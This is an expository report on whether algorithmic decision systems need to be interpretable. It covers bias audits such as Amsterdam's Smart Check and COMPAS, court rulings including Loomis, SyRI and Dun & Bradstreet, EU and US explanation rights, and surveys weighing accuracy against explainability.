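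The city had not tested for bias against parents, but the totals showed that they were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting had widened this gap. Nobody has fully explained why the other biases reversed in the pilot, although the model's curves were available. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not which applicants received them.

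Publishing a description of the model did not keep the public well informed either. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, marks the model as out of use. But it still includes the city's claim, made before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Amsterdam had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city couldn't directly observe how caseworkers reached their decisions, but it could count their mistakes in the same way as the model's. It went back to relying on caseworkers after the pilot.

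### When someone has to read the model

| Case | Who found the fault | What they used | Was reading the model necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: asthma lowers predicted risk | Researchers and doctors on the project | A readable model trained on the same records | No for the neural networks, but reading another model prompted the question |
| COMPAS: unequal error rates | Journalists | Scores and public criminal records | No, but checking a single score or the role of race requires the formula |
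| Health-care algorithm: sicker Black patients get the same score | Academic researchers | Scores, medical records and the prediction target | No |
| Smart Check: unequal wrongful flags | City analysts, then journalists | Flags, checked outcomes and group membership | No |

People can find bias without a transparent model. Three of the four faults were unequal results, and people found all three by comparing scores or decisions with what later happened or with people's health. These comparisons needed data about individuals, which an organisation can withhold even if it publishes its model.

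There is better support for the narrower claim that reading a model can reveal a faulty basis for its predictions that nobody had thought to test, as with asthma. Publishing the formula would let someone like Rodríguez prove that a mistake mattered. Being able to run a secret model can also expose some problems. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how journalists tested the boosted-tree model that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The journalists ran it on anonymised data about residents and found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others.

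### Faults that nobody reported

These cases are known because somebody found a fault and published it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Without the journalists, Rotterdam's model might never have appeared in any list of cases. Other models may have no reported bias only because nobody has checked them.

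Case reports can't show which method finds the larger share of faults, because nobody knows how many faulty models each method has been used on. Suppose that reading models exposed faults in 12 of 20 faulty models, while comparing outcomes exposed faults in 30 of 200. Reading would have found fewer faults but succeeded 60% of the time instead of 15%. Famous cases also tend to involve large groups and public records, which make unequal results easier to find than a rule in a private company's files that harms a few people.

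An experiment could provide the missing totals. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of models, give some auditors the models and others only the decisions and outcomes, and count how many faults each group finds. They should also include some models with no planted fault, to count the false alarms raised by auditors who suspect every unusual curve.

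## What courts and legislators require

Companies rarely publish the formula behind a score, so people who want to challenge one sometimes have to go to court. In the five rulings described here, judges in the United States and Europe decided how much those people may learn. None of the judges required a white-box model, and they cared mostly about whether people could understand a decision well enough to contest it. They disagreed about how much trade secrets could limit disclosure.

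### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing included his COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's record and the risk score. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

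Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The majority pointed out that he and the trial judge had the same report, which listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

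But checking the answers could not show Loomis whether COMPAS had calculated his score correctly. If a programming error had made it count each arrest twice, he could have confirmed that 12 was the right number and still received the wrong score. The lawyers also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being a man as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court accepted the use of gender because it made predictions more accurate, without establishing which description was right.

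The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have found signs of racial disparity.

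These warnings are the same on every report, so a judge can't use them to identify which scores are wrong. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, the warning that helped people was about the specific apartment they were pricing.

The court let Loomis's sentence stand largely because the trial judge later said it would have been exactly the same without the score. The judge's statement is weak evidence, since people are bad at identifying what influenced them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers had few answers to the justices' questions, and the court had turned down an offer from COMPAS's developer to file a brief.

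The ruling therefore requires a kind of justifiability from the judge rather than the model. A judge who gives good independent reasons may also consult a black-box model.

### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a secret formula owned by the software company SAS. The formula compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the average progress across Texas. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive years between 20% and 25% of them left. The teachers' union sued.

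SAS did not show its formula to the district either. The district never checked the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. An expert working for the union could not reproduce them either, although he had much more access to the computer code than any teacher would.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a drug test. An appeal court had overturned their dismissals because their urine samples had been destroyed, which made independent testing impossible. The judge concluded that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores, and he refused to throw out their due-process claim. His ruling allowed the claim to go to trial but did not decide it, and the district settled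 before a trial took place. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district agreed to stop using the evaluation system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees.

The judge wrote that if a public body bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. SAS can therefore keep its formula secret, though it may lose the public body as a customer.

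The courts in Houston and Wisconsin treated secrecy differently partly because of how much the scores counted. The Wisconsin court found that Loomis's score had received little or no weight. The Houston school district called its score just one factor, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

A readable formula can still produce scores that nobody can verify without a lot of confidential data. To find mistakes in their scores, the teachers would have needed other students' results as well as the formula. For example, a teacher whose students gain 10 points is above average if the true average is 9, but looks below average if it is wrongly recorded as 12. The district told teachers that correcting one score could change everybody else's.

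The judge considered whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly separately from whether they measured good teaching. He dismissed the claim about measuring good teaching under a very lenient test, which allows governments to use "blunt tools" that work only marginally. The Constitution thus protected the teachers much better against mistakes in the calculation than against a poor choice of what to calculate.

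### The Dutch fraud detection system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked records that separate public bodies held on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits, and produced a "risk report" on anyone it flagged as worth investigating. The ministry could keep a report for two years, and people found out about their own only if they asked. Civil society groups, a trade union and two individuals took the state to court.

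The Hague District Court declared in 2020 that the law behind SyRI had no binding effect (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The judges weighed the benefits of fighting fraud against the intrusion into private life, and found that the law did not strike a fair balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government had refused to give meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions, and that the court was not persuaded that the risk model had to stay hidden. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

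The outcome was the opposite of the one in Wisconsin, and the burden of proof helps explain why. When nobody can see how a model works, the side that has to prove something about it tends to lose. Loomis had to prove that his judge had relied on an improper factor, so the secrecy of COMPAS weakened his case. In the SyRI case, the state had to justify an intrusion into private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and SyRI's secrecy made that harder.

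The Hague court rejected the SyRI law in its existing form but did not reject risk models in general. A government could try again with a black-box model if it disclosed more and let an independent party check the results.

### Credit scores under European data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes without human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one such decision. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

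Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in the preamble, which is not binding in itself. Tajouri and colleagues note that some researchers criticised the imprecise wording and doubted that a right to explanation was feasible.

Many lenders buy their credit scores from other companies, which makes it unclear who decided whether to lend. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and roughly how its method worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

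The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had bought and the agency would not have to. The court set no percentage for "strongly". If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the agency would struggle to deny that its score decides the outcome, but it has a stronger argument if loan officers approve 400 of them.

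### What counts as meaningful information

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an agency has to tell people, which the SCHUFA ruling had not settled. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

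An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company added nothing, so another court had to work out what information the company had to give CK. The court's expert proposed a long list that included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

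The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let people understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court reasoned that people need to understand a decision in order to contest it. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated to explain.

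The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. A company can work this out even for a neural network by rerunning it with different data. The GDPR therefore requires a readable explanation, but not a readable model. The explanation must also be faithful to what the company actually did, so a merely plausible one would not comply.

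Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger such a secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that this blanket exclusion conflicted with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must instead show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Unlike the courts in Wisconsin and Houston, the Court of Justice provided a way for someone independent to examine a model that the public cannot.

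### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply when loan officers make their own decisions and use a score as only one consideration. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even when a person has the final say. Someone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Euronews (2025) reports that assessing loan applications is one of the high-risk uses. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

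Article 86's starting date has become confusing. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk uses, such as lending, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it appears to apply already. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right covers no systems before then. An applicant who relies on Article 86 will probably face that objection until a court decides the question.

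One of the postponed duties is to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This comes closer to regulating the model itself but still does not require a white-box model. A bank could argue that good documentation and a reliable post-hoc explanation are enough. Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "explanation" or explicitly requires organisations to justify their decisions.

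The amendments deal with bias detection separately, in a new Article 4a. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This removes an obstacle to comparing refusal rates between groups, but it does not make a model more readable.

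### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

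The duty to give specific reasons has no exception for complicated models. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position that a lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own algorithm. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on a standard form if the real reason was something else. The bureau can withdraw such guidance at any time, but the duty would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

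Regulation B leaves lenders some freedom in choosing which reasons to report. Its commentary allows them to compare a refused applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed. On the loan scorecard, the two methods produce different reasons. Relative to the average applicant, the refused applicant's two defaults and low income both raised the score, so the bank would report both. The applicants who only just pass, with a score of 0.40, all have one default, a low income and a steady job. The refused applicant differs from them only in having a second default, so the bank would report only the defaults. Both notices are lawful, but an applicant who received the first might look for a better-paid job, which would not have secured the loan.

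### What the refused applicant would hear

The same applicant, with a score of 0.65, would receive a different account under each law:

| Law | When it applies | What the bank might have to say |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Software decides alone, or the bank relies strongly on a score | "We used your defaults, income and job. With one default instead of two, we would have approved the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank bases its decision on a high-risk system, even if an officer decides | "The system rated your risk as high. An officer reviewed your file and refused the loan mainly because of your two defaults." |
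| US credit law | Any refusal of credit, with or without a computer | "Main reason: two recent defaults." |

The bank could make all of these statements if it used the neural network instead of the scorecard. Removing one default would have reversed the network's decision too. The scorecard makes compliance cheaper and lets the applicant check the bank's answer, but no law in the table requires the bank to use a scorecard.

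The bank would not have to defend its rule either. Its answer could be complete under any of the three laws without explaining why each default adds 0.25, which is a question of justifiability.

### Legally sufficient and true

Statutes and judgments are the best evidence of what institutions accept as a sufficient account, but much weaker evidence of whether such accounts are true or help anyone. The Wisconsin court expected its warnings to help judges give scores the right weight, and the Court of Justice expected explanations to help people contest decisions, but neither court had data on whether they do. Disputes that reach a court are also unusual, because someone has to notice a problem and find the money or allies to pursue it.

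CK's case shows that an authority can accept an explanation as sufficient even when it is inaccurate. After the 2019 ruling, she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. Yet the company had described her credit as very good, and she had been unable to get a €10 phone contract. She could see that something was wrong only because the explanation contradicted the result. If the company had sent her an equally inaccurate explanation that ended in a bad score, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

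## Surveys of the public and of practitioners

In a 2024 UK survey, 8% of people put accuracy ahead of explanations for AI decisions. In two UK citizens' juries, about nine in ten votes on medical decisions went to the most accurate system, which gave no explanation. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked.

### Important until it costs accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK who were not AI experts. They called an AI system explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. In the first study, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important explainability was for 20 uses of AI, "even if it performs accurately". The median was 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news and 2 for organising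 photos. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided and AI that only advised. Two larger samples, which matched the US and UK populations in age, race and gender, gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI allocated. The 84 participants read four versions of each of five scenarios, including vaccines, hiring and standby seats on flights. High stakes raised how important participants found an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. In another study, people rated separate systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and cared only slightly less about explanations for the more accurate ones.

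These ratings involved no trade-off. In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that was "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average they favoured accuracy, and they did so more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same situations in which people had rated explanations most important.

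In both studies, the average preference for accuracy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral midpoint, so many answers favoured explainability. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues concede that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

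### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives people time to learn about a question before they answer it. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers chose jurors to resemble the English population and paid them £500 for five days. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios in small groups and voted anonymously on which of three systems to use in each:

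| Jurors (of 36) | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the expert system: less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose the random forest: as accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose deep learning: more accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
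| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought greater accuracy would save lives and waste fewer donated kidneys. They had heard that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

Jurors saw accuracy as less valuable in recruitment because they doubted that there is a single best person for a job. They thought feedback could help rejected candidates do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to work on. They also worried that the training data would reflect past prejudice, which they thought an explanation would help people notice and challenge. Some jurors argued instead that AI could correct the biases of individual officers.

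The two juries mostly agreed, except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the random forest. The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between medicine and the other fields. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. In the others, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, and nobody spoke as a rejected job applicant.

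Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that citizens might not want a rule entitling people to an explanation in all circumstances. The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries for their guidance on explaining AI decisions.

### Choosing a system for other people to use

A hospital or bank that buys an AI system, called a deployer in EU law, chooses between accuracy and transparency before any patient or applicant is involved. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, by Hunsicker, König and Langer, describes a 2025 experiment that put 468 people in the deployer's position. Each person chose one of three systems for a single use: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The fully transparent system was right 75% of the time,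 the partly transparent one 85% and the opaque one 95%.

Overall, about a third of the participants chose each system. Medicine again stood out, with about 43% choosing the opaque system, compared with about 30% in the other three fields, according to the fitted statistical model. But the field of use, the wording and the participants' accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who generally trust technology tended to choose accuracy, and those who enjoy exploring how it works tended to choose transparency.

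Half of the participants read about error rates instead of accuracy rates, for example 5% wrong instead of 95% right. The wording did not significantly change their choices, but those who read about accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more and thought it more competent. A supplier could therefore gain some trust by reporting accuracy rates instead of error rates, without improving its product.

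The participants were not professional buyers, and the study took them about seven minutes. A real deployer would have more information and more to lose.

### A national survey and an experiment with job seekers

The UK survey asked a more general question. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports the second and latest wave, run with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. The 3,513 respondents read that AI may decide faster and more accurately than a human, but that it may not always be possible to explain its decisions, and then chose between several statements. Of the respondents, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, while 8% put accuracy first. The first wave, described in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), had similar results.

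The report calls this a strong preference for explanations over accuracy, but the 62% appears to include 37% who said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. That would leave only about a quarter who accepted decisions by AI but always wanted an explanation. People aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy, while those aged 55 and over most often said that humans should always make the decisions.

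An experiment with job seekers separated the wish for a human from the wish for an explanation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 Americans eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system they would rather face. Because the researchers assigned the features at random, they could measure how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen:

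| Change to the hiring system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

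Participants valued an explanation, but less than half as much as a human decision or the large cut in errors. They valued it about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. If people wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common. Some may see an explanation as a matter of respect, though the experiment didn't test their motives. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants didn't have to read the explanation or judge its quality.

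### Why the answers differ

One person can consistently give all these answers. Someone who would give up three percentage points of accuracy for an explanation, but not twenty, would rate explanations as important and agree in a general survey that decisions should come with one. In an experiment where the opaque system is twenty points more accurate, they would still choose it. Many jurors answered this way. Thirteen of the 36 called an explanation important for kidney matching, but only three chose a system that offered one.

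The size of the sacrifice therefore matters, but most of these studies leave it vague or make it large. Hunsicker's participants had to give up 20 points for full transparency. On tabular data such as credit records, the actual loss is often only a point or two, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would choose for an ordinary loan model.

Participants also had to accept without proof that the trade-off existed. Nussberger and colleagues mention officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" when Covid vaccines went to administrators before frontline health workers. The algorithm turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

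The results also depend on which answers people could give. The national survey let people reject decisions by AI altogether, and more than a third did. The jurors and Hunsicker's participants had to choose one of three automated systems, so someone who wanted a human to decide could not say so.

Deliberation gives people more information before they answer. In the national survey, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether people will repay a loan, so most gave their views on a use of AI that was new to them. The jurors had days to consider what an explanation would be for. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023), in *What do the public think about AI?*, treat the two methods as complementary, since surveys can represent a whole population and deliberation can produce informed, reasoned conclusions. Deliberation may help explain why nearly nine in ten jurors chose the opaque system for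 strokes, compared with about 43% of Hunsicker's participants for eye disease. But the diseases, the descriptions of accuracy and the witnesses also differed, and no jury votes from before the discussions were published.

These preferences are good evidence of what people will accept or demand, but they do not settle what explanations people are owed. The public might have little objection to a hospital matching kidneys with an opaque but very accurate system, yet the hospital might still owe reasons to a patient who keeps being passed over. Most jurors could approve of the system and be wrong about what that patient is entitled to. A majority could also demand explanations that nobody has a duty to provide.

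### Who uses explanations at work

In practice, applicants and patients seldom see explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 50 people from 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* and found that most organisations used explanations internally, to help engineers debug their models. In an early summary, based on just over 30 of the interviews, the next most common users were experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The most common method was to score the importance of each input, usually with the Shapley values that SHAP calculates.

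Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that interpretability work starts before a model exists. At banks, developers ask business analysts which inputs make sense, and some write a document with the compliance team to justify each input. Once practitioners have a model, they test it on cases where they know what it should do, and rank its inputs by importance. One consultant said the top inputs were usually banal, and that he began to learn something new at the fifth or sixth. Several practitioners had tried LIME and SHAP but felt uneasy about them. One found that LIME's results changed a lot from run to run.

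Once a model is in use, engineers look for the causes of unexpected predictions, which may lie in the data feed rather than the model. Bank staff need to explain loan refusals to customers. Doctors want to compare a model's reasoning with their own. One data scientist said they would rather know what they could change about a patient's condition than why the model made its prediction. Explanations also help colleagues trust each other's work, a benefit that a test on a single user would not measure.

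*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) suggests that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME explanations to show the inputs and outputs that matter most to the people receiving them. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites 22 interviews at the BBC, where official principles call for explainability but teams differ in how they interpret it.

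Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Eighteen cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity and 10 cited rigorous research.

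Twenty-six of the 34 said the explanations had helped at least moderately. Yet 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested whether the explanations were faithful or assumed that they were. People who liked explanations may have been more likely to answer the survey. Even without that bias, their satisfaction would not show that the explanations matched the models.
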